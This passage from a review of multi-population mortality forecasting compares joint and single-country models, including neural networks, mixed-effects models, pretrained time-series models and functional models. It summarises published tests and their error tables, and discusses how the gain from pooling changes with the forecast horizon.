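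A model that predicts next year's death rate only from a country's rates over the last 16 years gives the same forecast for any two countries with the same rates in those years. Other models also use a code for each country, a short list of numbers learned in training along with the other parameters. Countries with similar mortality tend to end up with similar codes. A mixed-effects model instead lets each country's parameters differ from the common ones and estimates how widely these differences, called random effects, vary. This is partial pooling applied to many parameters at once.

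A machine-learning model may be able to predict part of τ², the true variation between countries' drifts, from a country's history or code. Countries that are too different to share a common drift may then still benefit from a common model. However, the model's greater flexibility also allows it to fit noise.

The flexibility of machine-learning models also makes their good results hard to explain. A model may beat separate Lee–Carter forecasts because it uses other countries' data, or because it can describe curved trends and changing age patterns. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to train the same model on one country at a time, and few have done anything close to this.

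### The first neural networks

Research on neural networks for many countries began largely with Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *A neural network extension of the Lee–Carter model to multiple populations*. They considered the structure of existing joint models hard to justify and the models themselves difficult to fit. Their network works as follows:

1. The inputs are the calendar year, age, sex and country. The year enters as a number, and each age, sex and country has a code of a few numbers.
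2. The network joins the year and the codes into one list. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of this list and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. Later layers do the same with the results of the layer before.
3. The last layer combines everything into one number, the log death rate.
4. Training adjusts the weights and the codes together to reduce the error over all countries, ages and years.

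Lee–Carter fixes in advance how age and year combine, whereas the network learns from the data how age, year, sex and country combine. With 100 ages and 50 years of data, Lee–Carter needs about 250 parameters for each population. Adding a country to the network adds only the few numbers that encode that country, which helps when the country has little data.

The user makes a forecast by entering a future year, rather than by extrapolating an index with a random walk. The long-range forecast therefore depends partly on the choice of nonlinear function. With one common choice, forecasts far beyond the data change linearly with the year, while with another they level off.

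Richman and Wüthrich trained their networks on data for 1950 to 1999 and forecast death rates up to 2016. Their best network was more accurate than separate Lee–Carter models and two joint statistical models for 51 of the 76 populations. The network both pooled data across countries and was more flexible than Lee–Carter, so it is unclear from this comparison which of the two helped.

Coherence requires that countries' forecasts not drift apart over time. In *Locally-coherent multi-population mortality modelling via neural networks* (2022), Francesca Perla and Salvatore Scognamiglio thought this too strong a requirement for all the countries in a large and varied collection. Their network sorts countries into groups during training and requires coherence only within each group. It learned four groups and forecast more accurately than several well-known statistical models, with far fewer parameters.

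Later researchers have tried many other network designs. *Mortality forecasting via multi task neural networks* attributes the interest in them to the fact that a forecaster need not specify how age and year interact, and that one network can handle several populations. *A brief review of deep learning methods in mortality forecasting* notes that Lee–Carter models struggle with nonlinear trends and with differences between populations. *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates* (Petnehazi, Gall and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to weigh most heavily, forecast mortality better than Lee–Carter or older networks.

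### Forecasts up to ten years ahead

Over horizons of up to nine years, a mixed-effects model clearly beat separate Lee–Carter models for nearly every population in one test. Dastranj and Kolář (2023), in *Age-Gender-Country-Specific Death Rates Modelling and Forecasting*, used the six European countries that Enchev and colleagues had studied. For each country they calculate a yearly index, the average log death rate of men and women together, with separate values for ages up to 40 and above 40. Their model for the log death rate contains

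- a constant for each age and sex, the same in every country
- the country's index and its square, with coefficients that depend on age and sex but not on country
- the square of a similar index for all six countries together
- a trend by year of birth
- random effects that let each combination of country, sex and age depart from the common constant, the effect of the six-country index and the birth-year trend

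They forecast each country's index as a random walk with its own drift, so countries share mainly the age pattern through which the index acts, as in Kleinow's model. This design does not ensure that the forecasts are coherent.

The model, fitted to data from 1961–2010, forecast death rates for 2011–2019. Its mean squared error on log death rates was lower than Lee–Carter's in 11 of the 12 populations. The exception was Austrian women, for whom it was 2 percent higher, and the largest reduction was 73 percent, for Danish men. Averaged over the 12 populations, the squared error was 46 percent lower, which corresponds to an RMSFE about 27 percent lower.

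Pooling drifts could not plausibly produce a gain this large. In the most favourable case of the earlier illustration, pooling reduced the RMSFE by only 10 percent at a ten-year horizon, and this model does not pool the countries' own drifts. Other features, such as the squared terms and the separate index for young ages, probably account for much of the gain. Dastranj and Kolář also dropped the observations that the model fitted worst, about 15 percent of the data, and refitted it. All the forecasts start from a single year, 2010.

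The mixed-effects model also beat the Li–Lee model in all 12 populations, with a squared error 26 to 95 percent lower. This comparison used death rates rather than their logarithms, so it mostly reflects accuracy at old ages, where rates are highest. The journal version of the paper, Dastranj and Kolář (2025), reports the same ranking.

Models for weekly data forecast over a much shorter horizon and must also forecast seasonal variation. In *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data*, Miao, Li and Chen (2025) applied boosting to the Li–Lee model. Boosting fits a simple model, repeatedly fits another to the remaining errors, and adds up the results. The simple model is usually a small decision tree, but Miao and colleagues used Li–Lee in each round, typically for about eight rounds.

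Their data cover four age groups in 30 countries from 2015 to 2019. Winter deaths peak in the middle of the year in Australia and New Zealand, so they replaced these countries' rates with their reciprocals to line up the peaks. Taking reciprocals also turns a long-run fall in mortality into a rise, which matters little over a year but would make the method unsuitable for long forecasts.

They made forecasts from ten starting points in 2018. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true rate, over all weeks up to the horizon.

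| Model | Countries used | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted Li–Lee | All 30 | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Li–Lee | All 30 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Product-ratio, six components | All 30 | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Vector autoregression | One at a time | 8.1% | 10.3% |

The vector autoregression predicts each age group's rate from recent rates in the same country. It was the only single-country model in the comparison, and Miao and colleagues consider it poorly suited to long-run mortality trends. They did not test a Lee–Carter model fitted separately to each country with seasonal terms, which would be a fairer baseline. Boosting reduced the Li–Lee model's error by only 3 percent. Both versions pool the same 30 countries, so that gain comes from the flexibility boosting adds.

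Grouping countries by how fast their mortality was falling reduced the boosted model's first-year error a little further, from 5.91 to 5.78 percent. But Miao and colleagues describe the groups as reflecting trends over all of 2015 to 2019, which includes the years they forecast, so the improvement may be overstated. Two other groupings made almost no difference.

Petnehazi and colleagues compared models' forecasts 5, 10 and 20 years ahead on 50 series from the Human Mortality Database, some of which overlap, such as those for England and Wales and for the United Kingdom. They focused mainly on pretrained models, large networks that have already learned from many kinds of time series and can forecast a new one without further training. They tested Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. According to the models' documentation, neither was trained on mortality series.

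They also trained several models on mortality data from all the countries together, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest predicts a death rate from the 16 preceding values for the same age and country. The table gives the median error over all countries and ages, as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the true rate.

| Model | Mortality data used in training | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
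|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | One country | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| Lee–Carter with three components | One country | 9.6 | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| TimesFM | None | 11.4 | 15.5 | 23.8 |
| Chronos (46 million parameters) | None | 7.8 | 12.6 | 22.9 |
| Same Chronos model, trained further | All countries | 9.9 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| Random forest | All countries | 7.7 | 9.3 | 13.4 |

Without further training, Chronos clearly beat Lee–Carter in 5- and 10-year forecasts. It forecast each age in each country separately, so sharing information between countries cannot explain its success. Chronos did better partly because the Lee–Carter baseline was weak. Petnehazi and colleagues used every available year, including those before 1950 that many forecasters discard, and their Lee–Carter forecasts were particularly poor for countries with long records.

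### Forecasts 20 to 50 years ahead

At 20 years, the pretrained models lost their advantage. The version of Chronos in the table had a larger median error than Lee–Carter, and only the smallest of the three versions tested was about level with it. The random forest and the further-trained Chronos still led Lee–Carter, by seven and nearly six percentage points respectively. These leads would be expected if learning from many countries helped most at long horizons. However, Petnehazi and colleagues tested only the last 20 years of each series, so each country provides a single 20-year test.

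The test by Petnehazi and colleagues also gave the models trained on many countries some information about the future. They left out the last 20 years of each series during training, but the series end in different years. Russia's ends in 2014, so its test period begins in 1995, while Sweden's ends in 2023, so its training data run to 2003. The random forest could therefore learn from Swedish mortality in the late 1990s before forecasting Russian mortality for the same years. They acknowledge this problem and expect the effect to be small.

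In *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, Clark (2026) tested forecasts up to 50 years ahead. Clark starts with an array of death probabilities for 2 sexes, 110 ages, 48 countries and 274 years. He summarises it with a Tucker decomposition, which extends the singular value decomposition to arrays with more than two dimensions, and then reduces each country's mortality in each year to five scores. The first score describes the overall level of mortality and accounts for 92 percent of the variation.

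Clark found that countries at the same level of mortality tend to move in the same direction, so that the other scores change almost in step with the first. The forecast uses this regularity in three steps:

1. Estimate from all countries how fast the first score changes at each level of mortality, giving most weight to recent years.
2. Estimate, again from all countries, the usual value of the other four scores at each level.
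3. Start from the country's present level, move it forward at the estimated speed, and let the country's other scores drift towards their usual values, closing half the gap in 12 to 32 years.

Each country's drift therefore depends on its level of mortality and not on its own past trend. This is a stronger form of pooling than a common drift for all countries at all times, because it accounts for the part of τ² that mortality levels explain. Clark also tried mixing in a country's own speed over the previous five years. The best setting gave it no weight, but the choice of weight changed the average error by only a few hundredths of a year. Five yearly changes measure a trend very noisily, so a country's longer record may still contain useful information.

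For the test, Clark left out one country at a time, estimated the curves from the other 47, and forecast the missing country's life expectancy at birth from several starting years. The comparison included the single-country models of Lee and Carter and of Hyndman and Ullah. It also included a version of the method behind the United Nations' projections, in which gains in life expectancy depend on its current level and on country parameters drawn from a common distribution. The table gives average errors in years of life.

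| Method | Countries used | 1–5 years ahead | 26–50 years ahead | All horizons | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | The other 47 | 2.98 | 5.01 | 4.10 | +1.1 |
| Lee–Carter | One | 1.47 | 6.01 | 3.82 | −3.2 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | One | 1.09 | 6.79 | 4.09 | −3.5 |
| UN method | All 48 | 1.10 | 7.13 | 4.76 | +3.3 |

For the first few years, Clark's method had twice the error of Lee–Carter, whose forecasts started from the fitted curve rather than the observed rates. The methods had equal error around the twelfth year, and at 26 to 50 years Clark's error was 17 percent lower than Lee–Carter's and 26 percent lower than Hyndman–Ullah's. Both single-country models predicted much too little improvement in life expectancy, which is costly for a pension fund because people live longer than it has planned for.

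The long-range advantage may be smaller than it looks. Clark estimated the curves from all available years of the other 47 countries, and the weighting formula does not exclude years after the start of the forecast. A forecast for Italy from 1980 could therefore use French data from the 1990s, which Lee–Carter could not. Forecasts of more than 25 years also must start before 2000, so they all cover much the same decades of rapid improvement at older ages. Across all horizons, Clark's method had a larger root mean squared error than Lee–Carter, 6.5 years compared with 5.6, which suggests that some of its errors were very large.

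The UN method also learns from many countries, but it had the largest long-range error of the four, so pooling alone does not ensure accuracy. Clark attributes the error to the step that derives men's life expectancy from women's, which missed the narrowing of the gap between them since about 2000. When all countries share a poor assumption, it shifts every forecast in the same direction, and adding countries does not average out the error.

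Clark's comparison with single-country models covers only life expectancy, in which errors at different ages can cancel. For death rates by age, Clark compares the model only with the UN method, whose weighted average error on log rates was 2.7 times as large. The model also has no single-country version for comparison, because its speed curve needs data from countries at many different levels of mortality. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the curve's flexibility from the effect of using other countries' data.

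### The same model with and without other countries

The most direct test of sharing data across countries comes from life insurance. Nalmpatian, Heumann and colleagues (*Local and global mortality experience*, 2026) used an insurer's customer records from eight unnamed countries, covering about 9,400 deaths in 9.1 million person-years. They first trained boosted decision trees on all eight countries, using only variables that every country records, such as age and sex. They then trained a second set of trees for each country to correct the common predictions, using local information as well.

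They compared this two-step model with the same algorithm trained on one country, and with a single model for all countries that filled in missing local variables. The table gives the log-likelihood on data held back from training. Higher values (closer to zero here) mean better predictions.

| Model | Country 5 (1,816 deaths) | Country 7 (458 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| One country alone | −3,429 | −562 |
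| All countries, then local correction | −3,399 | −553 |
| One model for all countries | −3,938 | −568 |

Separate models beat full pooling, and a compromise between the two beat both, as the theory of partial pooling predicts when countries differ. But the result for full pooling partly reflects missing data, because the single model had to use invented values for variables that some countries did not record.

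Nalmpatian and colleagues report that the two-step model did best for nearly all countries and gained most in small ones. The gains in the table are modest: the log-likelihood improved by 0.9 percent for country 5 and 1.5 percent for country 7. In country 7, the root mean squared error was slightly worse than the local model's. The researchers chose the test data at random from the same years as the training data. This is a good test of whether other countries help to estimate present death rates, but it doesn't test forecasts of future trends.

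Dastranj and Kolář provide less direct evidence about forecasts. They fitted a simplified version of their mixed-effects model separately to 58 populations, with no information from other countries. It has the same form as Lee–Carter, but its index is the average log death rate, and random effects pull the coefficients for different ages towards each other. For ages 45 to 90 and the years 2000 to 2019, this version had a lower mean squared error than Lee–Carter in 43 of the 58 populations. Since a single-country model can beat Lee–Carter this often when it is estimated differently, it is harder to attribute the joint model's wins to data from the other five countries.

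In Miao and colleagues' weekly data, adding other countries' rates to a vector autoregression for one country raised its average error over the first year from 10.3 to 14.3 percent. They attribute the increase to the large number of parameters that the bigger model has to estimate from five years of data. Sharing data reduces estimation error only if the model also limits how many new parameters each country adds.

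The results of Petnehazi and colleagues suggest that the benefit of training on many countries depends on the horizon. At 5 years, adding two components to the Lee–Carter model closed 71 percent of the gap between it and the random forest, without any data from other countries. At 20 years, the same change closed only 28 percent. The effect of further training Chronos on mortality data also depended on the horizon. It raised the median error from 7.8 to 9.9 percent at 5 years but lowered it from 22.9 to 14.7 percent at 20.

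This fits the earlier derivation, in which the benefit of pooling grows with the horizon. But the additional training data included each country's own earlier death rates as well as those of other countries, and Chronos could have learned from either how mortality usually declines. Petnehazi and colleagues did not train a random forest or a Chronos model on one country alone, so their results do not show how much of the improvement at 20 years came from the other countries.

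## How much more accurate point forecasts become

Joint statistical models usually forecast death rates somewhat better than separate models for each country. In the most direct test, which pooled 32 countries and covered horizons of up to ten years, joint models cut the root mean square forecast error (RMSFE) by 5 to 7 percent on average, and the gains were larger for most of the longer horizons.

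Researchers use the same models to pool countries, regions of one country or, often, the men and women of one country. Most tests of forecasts more than 15 years ahead pool men and women. In these tests, joint models make forecasts considerably more accurate for men but often less accurate for women. This is only indirect evidence about whether pooling countries improves forecasts.

### Thirty-two countries, ten years ahead

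Tang and colleagues used data for 1960 to 2000 to sort countries into groups and fitted the four-part functional model within each group. They then forecast death rates for 2001 to 2010 and compared the errors with those of a Hyndman–Ullah model fitted to each country alone. The table gives the percentage change in RMSFE relative to the single-country model, calculated from their published averages. Negative numbers mean the joint model was more accurate. K-means formed the first groups, and the algorithm then reassigned countries to form the final groups.

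| Horizon | Women, first groups | Women, final groups | Men, first groups | Men, final groups | Both sexes combined, first groups | Both sexes combined, final groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −2.7 | −4.1 | −2.3 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| 3 years | −1.0 | −2.9 | −4.4 | −4.5 | −5.1 | −6.2 |
| 5 years | +0.2 | −4.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| 7 years | +3.4 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −7.1 | −4.8 | −9.4 |
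| 9 years | +5.3 | −9.5 | −4.2 | −10.3 | −5.6 | −9.8 |
| 10 years | +9.5 | −3.8 | −12.9 | −15.0 | −0.8 | −2.7 |
| Average, 1 to 10 | +1.8 | −4.9 | −5.5 | −7.1 | −3.8 | −6.8 |

With the final groups, the joint model was more accurate at every horizon. For men, the gain in accuracy rose from 2.8 percent at one year to 15 percent at ten. For women and for both sexes combined, it grew until the ninth year and then fell by more than half.

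That fall probably means little, because every ten-year forecast starts in 2000. The single-country model's error for men was also lower at ten years than at nine, although forecasting further ahead should not be easier. The steady growth in the gain from three to nine years ahead is better evidence than any ten-year figure.

Tang and colleagues report an average improvement of around 3 percent. Their figure is smaller than those in the table because they compare the best method with the second best, which is usually the same joint model with the first groups. It therefore measures the gain from better grouping within joint modelling, while the table shows the gain from joint modelling over single-country forecasts.

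For women, whether joint modelling helped depended on how countries were grouped. With the first groups, joint forecasts were more accurate than single-country forecasts up to four years ahead, equally accurate at five years, and almost 10 percent worse at ten. One of these groups paired Japan with Sweden, and another put Bulgaria and Hungary with Belarus, the Baltic states, Iceland and Luxembourg. The poor long-range results are more likely due to badly matched countries than to small groups. Small groups have less to gain from pooling, but the first groups for men were even smaller, two of them with a single country, and they did well.

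### What the gain consists of

Better estimates of the drift cannot account for all of this improvement. In the earlier illustration, which has as many yearly changes as the first model in this test, knowing the drift perfectly would lower the RMSFE by only about 1 percent at one year and 11 percent at ten. Tang and colleagues' joint model improved accuracy by 2.6 to 4.1 percent at one year, and by 15 percent at ten years for men.

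The growth of the errors with the horizon supports the same conclusion. In the illustration, the RMSFE is 3.5 times as large at ten years as at one year, but the single-country model's error for women rose by only 22 percent over the same span. Most of that model's ten-year error was therefore already present at one year, perhaps because of noise in the observed rates or a poor fit in the last year of data. A better drift estimate would not reduce such errors, but other features of the joint model might. It uses dynamic components and forecasts the scores jointly with a vector autoregression, whereas Hyndman and Ullah extrapolate each series separately.

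Testing two more models would help to separate these causes: a single-country model with the same components and autoregression, and the joint model with all 32 countries in one group, which would show how much the grouping matters. The published comparison includes neither, so the 5 to 7 percent is the gain from switching to Tang and colleagues' whole method, of which pooling is one part.

The errors are probably measured on death rates and not their logarithms, because the average RMSFE is only about 0.013. On the log scale, that would be a typical error of 1.3 percent, and children's death rates in a small country vary by far more than that through chance alone. If the errors are in the rates themselves, the average mostly reflects accuracy for people in their nineties, who die at about a thousand times the rate of young schoolchildren. That may be enough for a pension fund, but the average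 is then almost no guide to the accuracy of forecasts for the young.

### Borrowing an international trend

In *Modeling and forecasting sex differences in mortality*, Bergeron-Boucher, Canudas-Romo and colleagues (2018) fitted about fifteen models to data for 1960 to 1998 from 18 rich countries, then forecast life expectancy at birth for the 15 years from 1999 to 2013. They left out countries with fewer than half a million people and eastern Europe, where the usual methods fail because of breaks in the trend.

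The study grouped the models by whether they link the two sexes. For women, the models without this link, called "independent", were the most accurate on average. Two of these models do link countries, and they did especially well. One is the Li–Lee model with a common trend taken from an average of industrialised countries. The other applies the same idea to CoDa, a model that forecasts how deaths are distributed over ages instead of forecasting death rates, and it was the most accurate of all for women.

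The same model was part of the best forecast for men. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues' method derives men's death rates from a forecast for women, and it was most accurate when that forecast came from the country-linked CoDa model. For each sex, the most accurate method therefore borrowed information from other countries. It is less clear how much this borrowing contributed, because the main comparison has a single forecast origin, 1998, and its countries all cover the same 15 years.

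The earlier test that paired other countries with Japan gave larger gains, though probably inflated ones, because its choice of leaders relied on hindsight.

### Regions of one country

Pooling should work better for regions within a country than for countries. The regions share a health system and national policies, so their true trends should be similar, and many have small populations and noisy records. By the earlier derivation, other populations' data help most under these conditions.

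Gao, Shang and Yang (2018), in *High-dimensional functional time series forecasting*, tested their factor model on the 47 prefectures of Japan. They first fitted it to data for 1975 to 2000, then added a year of data at a time, forecasting up to ten years ahead within 2001 to 2015. The comparison was again a Hyndman–Ullah model fitted to each population separately.

| Change in error from the joint model | Women | Men |
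|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, 1 year | −6% | −2% |
| Absolute error, 10 years | −19% | −12% |
| Squared error, 1 year | −2% | +2% |
| Squared error, 10 years | −13% | +8% |

For women, the joint model reduced the average absolute error over all horizons in 45 of the 47 prefectures. For men, the absolute and squared errors give conflicting results. The joint model must therefore have made most forecasts for men slightly more accurate but some of the worst ones, which dominate a squared error, even worse. A government planning for the whole country could accept this, but a prefecture with one of the bad forecasts would not. Pooling had the same drawback in the tests on house prices and inflation.

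Shang ran a longer test on six Australian states, with data for 1950 to 2003 and horizons of up to 30 years. With men and women combined, the multilevel functional model forecast both death rates and life expectancy most accurately, and separate models for each state did worst. The first forecasts in this test use only 24 years of data, less than the longest horizon, and a separate model has the least information at that point. Only the separate forecasts diverged between states.

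Shair, Purcal and Parr (2017), in *Evaluating extensions to coherent mortality forecasting models*, compared two ways of grouping populations in Malaysia. Joint models that linked ethnic groups gave better results than those that linked men and women. Both kinds of model kept forecasts from diverging, so the benefit depends on which populations are grouped as well as on that constraint.

### Men and women of one country

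Shang also made the longest of these comparisons of linked and separate models, using data on men and women in 16 rich countries. The records start between 1751 (Sweden) and 1947 (Austria and Japan). Shang held out the last 30 years of each record and forecast 1 to 30 years ahead. The table gives RMSFEs averaged over all 30 horizons, for death rates (deaths per 100 person-years) and life expectancy at birth (years).

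| Model | Links men and women | Death rates, women | Death rates, men | Life expectancy, women | Life expectancy, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyndman–Ullah | No | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 3.11 |
| Multilevel functional | Yes | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 2.28 |
| Product-ratio | Yes | 1.32 | 1.22 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| Lee–Carter | No | 1.68 | 1.74 | 2.36 | 3.10 |
| Li–Lee | Yes | 1.76 | 1.36 | 3.03 | 2.00 |

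Each linked model in the table was more accurate than its separate counterpart for men and less accurate for women. The multilevel model reduced the error in men's death rates by 8 percent and raised the error in women's by 13 percent, so the average error for the two sexes was about the same as with separate models. The trade-off was better for life expectancy, where the error fell by 27 percent for men and rose by 7 percent for women.

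The table also shows that the apparent gain from pooling depends on the baseline. For men, replacing Lee–Carter with Li–Lee cut the error in death rates by 22 percent, but replacing it with the single-population Hyndman–Ullah model cut the error by 24 percent. A comparison with Lee–Carter alone would have made this gain look like an effect of pooling, although a better separate model also delivers it.

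Hyndman, Booth and Yasmeen found the same contrast when they introduced the product-ratio method. Shang reports that their method was much more accurate than separate models for men and slightly less accurate for women. Shair and colleagues found that linked models were more accurate overall than separate ones in both Australia and Malaysia. The most accurate linked model was the product-ratio method in Australia and, in Malaysia, a common-factor model that treats deaths as Poisson counts.

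The errors in men's forecasts look more like bias than noise. The separate functional models missed men's life expectancy by 3.06 years on average, and their forecasts were too low by an average of 3.05 years. Almost all of them were therefore too low, whereas noise would have made some too high. Noise is still one possible reason why men gain from pooling, because a noisier population should benefit more, and men's death rates varied 10 to 24 percent more than women's in Shang's 16 countries.

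Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues recount that women's life expectancy pulled ahead of men's in industrialised countries after the 1940s, and that men have been catching up in most of them since the 1970s or 1980s. A model fitted only to men's data up to 1980 therefore extends their slow progress and misses the speed-up that followed. Linking the sexes moves each forecast towards the other's trend, so the model projects faster progress for men and slower progress for women.

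Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues observed this pull. Models based on an average of the sexes lowered women's forecasts, which were already too low. The exception was CoDa, which on its own overestimated women's life expectancy in these years. The pull towards the men's forecast improved it because the two errors happened to offset each other.

Their alternative uses the trend in women's death rates to help forecast men's, without making the women's forecasts any less accurate. The forecaster first projects women's death rates with any model, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of men's to women's rates at each age. This is split into its average and a part that changes over time, with one index for ages under 45 and another for older ages. Excess deaths among men come largely from accidents at young ages and from cancer in later life, and the two have followed different trends. Both indices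 return to a stable level, so the forecasts for the two sexes do not drift apart.

This method gave the most accurate forecast of men's life expectancy in all of the 18 countries except France, Japan and the United States. For women, separate models were more accurate than linked ones in only 10 of the 18, so the case against linking the sexes when forecasting women's life expectancy is weaker than it appears from the averages.

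### A case where women gained as well

Lam and Wang (2022), in *Multipopulation mortality modelling and forecasting*, tested several functional models on men and women in ten countries, using data for 1950 to 2010. They made ten forecasts at each horizon, from successive starting years. If the last target year was 2010, the 20-year forecasts started between 1981 and 1990. Their best model, which they call coherent, has a common trend and lets each sex deviate from it only temporarily, as Li–Lee does. Unlike Li–Lee, it gives recent years more weight and uses several components. The table shows the change in error on log death rates, relative to separate functional models, for the coherent model and two other joint models.

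| Horizon | Coherent model, men | Coherent model, women | Coherent model, average | Product-ratio, average | Joint model without the constraint, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −5.6% | −7.3% | −6.4% | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| 10 years | −11.5% | −11.1% | −11.4% | −2.8% | +0.8% |
| 15 years | −18.3% | −10.5% | −14.8% | −6.0% | +1.2% |
| 20 years | −21.6% | −6.2% | −15.0% | −8.2% | +1.0% |

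The model in the last column extracts shared components from both sexes at once, with the same weighting of recent years, but does not prevent their forecasts from drifting apart. It did no better than separate models at any horizon. Fitting the populations together was therefore not enough to improve accuracy, and the gain came from assuming that the difference between them would stabilize. That gain grew with the horizon, as one would expect if separate forecasts were diverging when the real populations were not.

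At 20 years, nearly all of the average gain for women comes from Japan, where their error fell by 42 percent. Without Japan, the average error for women was almost exactly the same as with separate models. The coherent model was better for women in five of the ten countries and worse in Australia, Belgium, France, Italy and Spain. The gain for men is much more robust. The coherent model was better for them in every country except Japan, and the average reduction in error is still 17 percent without Spain, where the gain was largest.

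Lam and Wang measure errors in log death rates, while Shang measures them in the rates themselves, where the oldest ages dominate. This may be part of the reason why results for women were worse in Shang's test. The studies also differ in period and in how they weight recent years, and no one has varied these factors one at a time.

### The tests side by side

The first fitting period is the data used to make the earliest forecasts in each test. Unless otherwise noted in the table, changes are relative to separate models and averaged over all horizons. A minus sign means the joint model was more accurate.

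| Test | Populations pooled | First fitting period | Longest horizon | Separate baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 32 countries, in groups | 1960–2000 | 10 years | Hyndman–Ullah | Women −5%, men −7% |
| Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues, country link | 18 countries | 1960–1998 | 15 years | Several, including Lee–Carter | Most accurate for women |
| Japan as leader | 17 countries, each paired with Japan | 1950 to about 1990 | 20 years | Separate functional models | Women −17%, men −41% |
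| Gao and colleagues | 47 Japanese prefectures | 1975–2000 | 10 years | Hyndman–Ullah | Absolute error: women −13%, men −6% |
| Shang, states | 6 Australian states | 1950–1973 | 30 years | Hyndman–Ullah | More accurate |
| Shang, sexes | Men and women in 16 countries | Start of record to about 1980 | 30 years | Hyndman–Ullah | Women +13%, men −8% |
| Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues, sex ratio | Men and women in 18 countries | 1960–1998 | 15 years | Several, including Lee–Carter | Best for men in 15 countries |
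| Lam and Wang | Men and women in 10 countries | 1950 to about 1981 | 20 years | Hyndman–Ullah, recent years weighted | At 20 years: women −6%, men −22% |

Joint models are more accurate in every row that pools countries or regions, for women as well as men. Women's forecasts lose accuracy when researchers pool the sexes, which makes sense if the cause is a difference in trend between men and women. Pooling women across neighbouring countries avoids this problem unless the group includes countries where mortality is falling more slowly.

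The agreement among these eight rows is weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be. The data overlap almost completely, since most of the tests use the same rich countries in the same database and forecast some part of the period from 1980 to 2015. Nearly all the researchers were also testing a method of their own, and people seldom publish a new method that performs worse than existing ones.

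### From ten years to fifty

Pension forecasts cover 30 to 50 years, but the clearest test of pooling countries covers only ten. The same ten-year result can lead to very different conclusions about accuracy at 30 years, depending on why pooling improved the forecasts.

In the earlier illustration with 40 years of data, suppose a joint model lowers the RMSFE by 5 percent at ten years. If all of that comes from a better estimate of a constant drift, the advantage grows to about 11 percent at 30 years and 15 percent at 50. If it comes instead from a better fit in the starting year, the advantage stays the same in absolute size while the rest of the error grows, so it falls to about 1 percent at 30 years.

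A joint model can forecast better than separate models at short range but worse later, if it starts from a better estimate of present rates but gives a country the wrong trend. The drift derivation shows that pooling drifts alone cannot improve forecasts at one horizon and worsen them at another, but it does not rule this out for a model that does several things at once. Forecasts from Tang and colleagues' first groups for women were 2.7 percent better than separate forecasts after one year and 9.5 percent worse after ten, and a test that stopped at four years would have favored them.

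How the gain changes with the horizon is therefore more useful to a forecaster than the average gain. In Tang and colleagues' final groups, Gao and colleagues' prefectures and Lam and Wang's ten countries, the gain mostly grew with the horizon, which is consistent with a better trend and not only a better starting point. The evidence for countries covers horizons up to nine or ten years. Lam and Wang's evidence extends to 20 years, but it is for men and women rather than countries, and the gain hardly grew between 15 and 20 years.

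In one comparison, Shang tested forecasts 30 years ahead from a model that pools countries, the Bayesian method behind the United Nations' projections. Shang fitted both this method and the multilevel model, which links only the sexes, to data up to 1979 and compared their forecasts of women's life expectancy in 16 countries.

| Year forecast | Multilevel model, average error in years | Bayesian method, average error in years |
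|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| 1989 | 1.58 | 0.72 |
| 1994 | 2.10 | 0.86 |
| 1999 | 2.44 | 0.98 |
| 2004 | 3.14 | 1.22 |
| 2009 | 3.57 | 1.20 |

The Bayesian method's accuracy advantage over the multilevel model grew from 37 percent at five years to 66 percent at thirty, and by 2009 its forecasts were closer in all 16 countries. Linking women's mortality to men's made the multilevel model less accurate, but in Shang's main test it raised the error for women's life expectancy by only 7 percent, so it can hardly explain a gap this wide.

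This result is still weak evidence that pooling countries improves forecasts 30 years ahead, partly because all the forecasts start in 1979. Shang credits the method's success partly to forecasting life expectancy directly, rather than through death rates, and partly to its prior assumptions, which statisticians chose after the test years were over. For men, the multilevel model gave better point forecasts. Clark's longer test also found problems with a version of the same method for men.

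More data from after 2010 would help, and some of the tests above include a few of those years. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues' forecasts run to 2013, those for Japan to 2014, and Gao and colleagues' to 2015. But each new year adds little to the record, and a 15-year forecast that ends in 2015 still starts in 2000.

A proper test at 50 years is possible for only some countries. A forecast that ends in 2023 must start in 1973, and having 50 years of data before that requires a record that begins by 1924. Of Shang's 16 countries, all but Austria, Japan and the United States have one. Each of the remaining 13 would provide one such forecast, or a few nearly identical ones covering the same half century. Duerst and colleagues also found that single-country forecasts from the middle of the twentieth century did unusually badly, so a joint model that beat them might have done so because of the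 odd trends of that period.

In tests of forecasts up to 10 to 15 years ahead, pooling well-matched countries improved accuracy by several percent, and the gain was generally still growing at the longest horizons tested. The claim that pooling improves accuracy by 20 percent or more at 30 or 50 years depends on theory and on the assumption that the countries' trends will stay as similar as they were when the forecaster grouped them.

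## What joint modelling does to prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 80 percent. An insurer that sells annuities cares about the limits of this range as much as its centre, because it must hold enough capital in case its customers live longer than it forecast. In published tests, joint models improve intervals far more than they improve point forecasts. But researchers rarely publish the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals, and joint models can understate uncertainty in ways that single-country models do not.

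### How forecasters build an interval

The simplest way to calculate a prediction interval starts from a formula for the error variance. If forecast errors are normally distributed, an 80 percent interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the central forecast, and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96. In the earlier illustration with 40 years of data, a separate forecast has an error variance of 52.5 at 30 years ahead, so the 80 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 9.3. Pooling 20 countries with identical drifts and independent shocks lowers the variance to 31.1 and the margin to 7.1.

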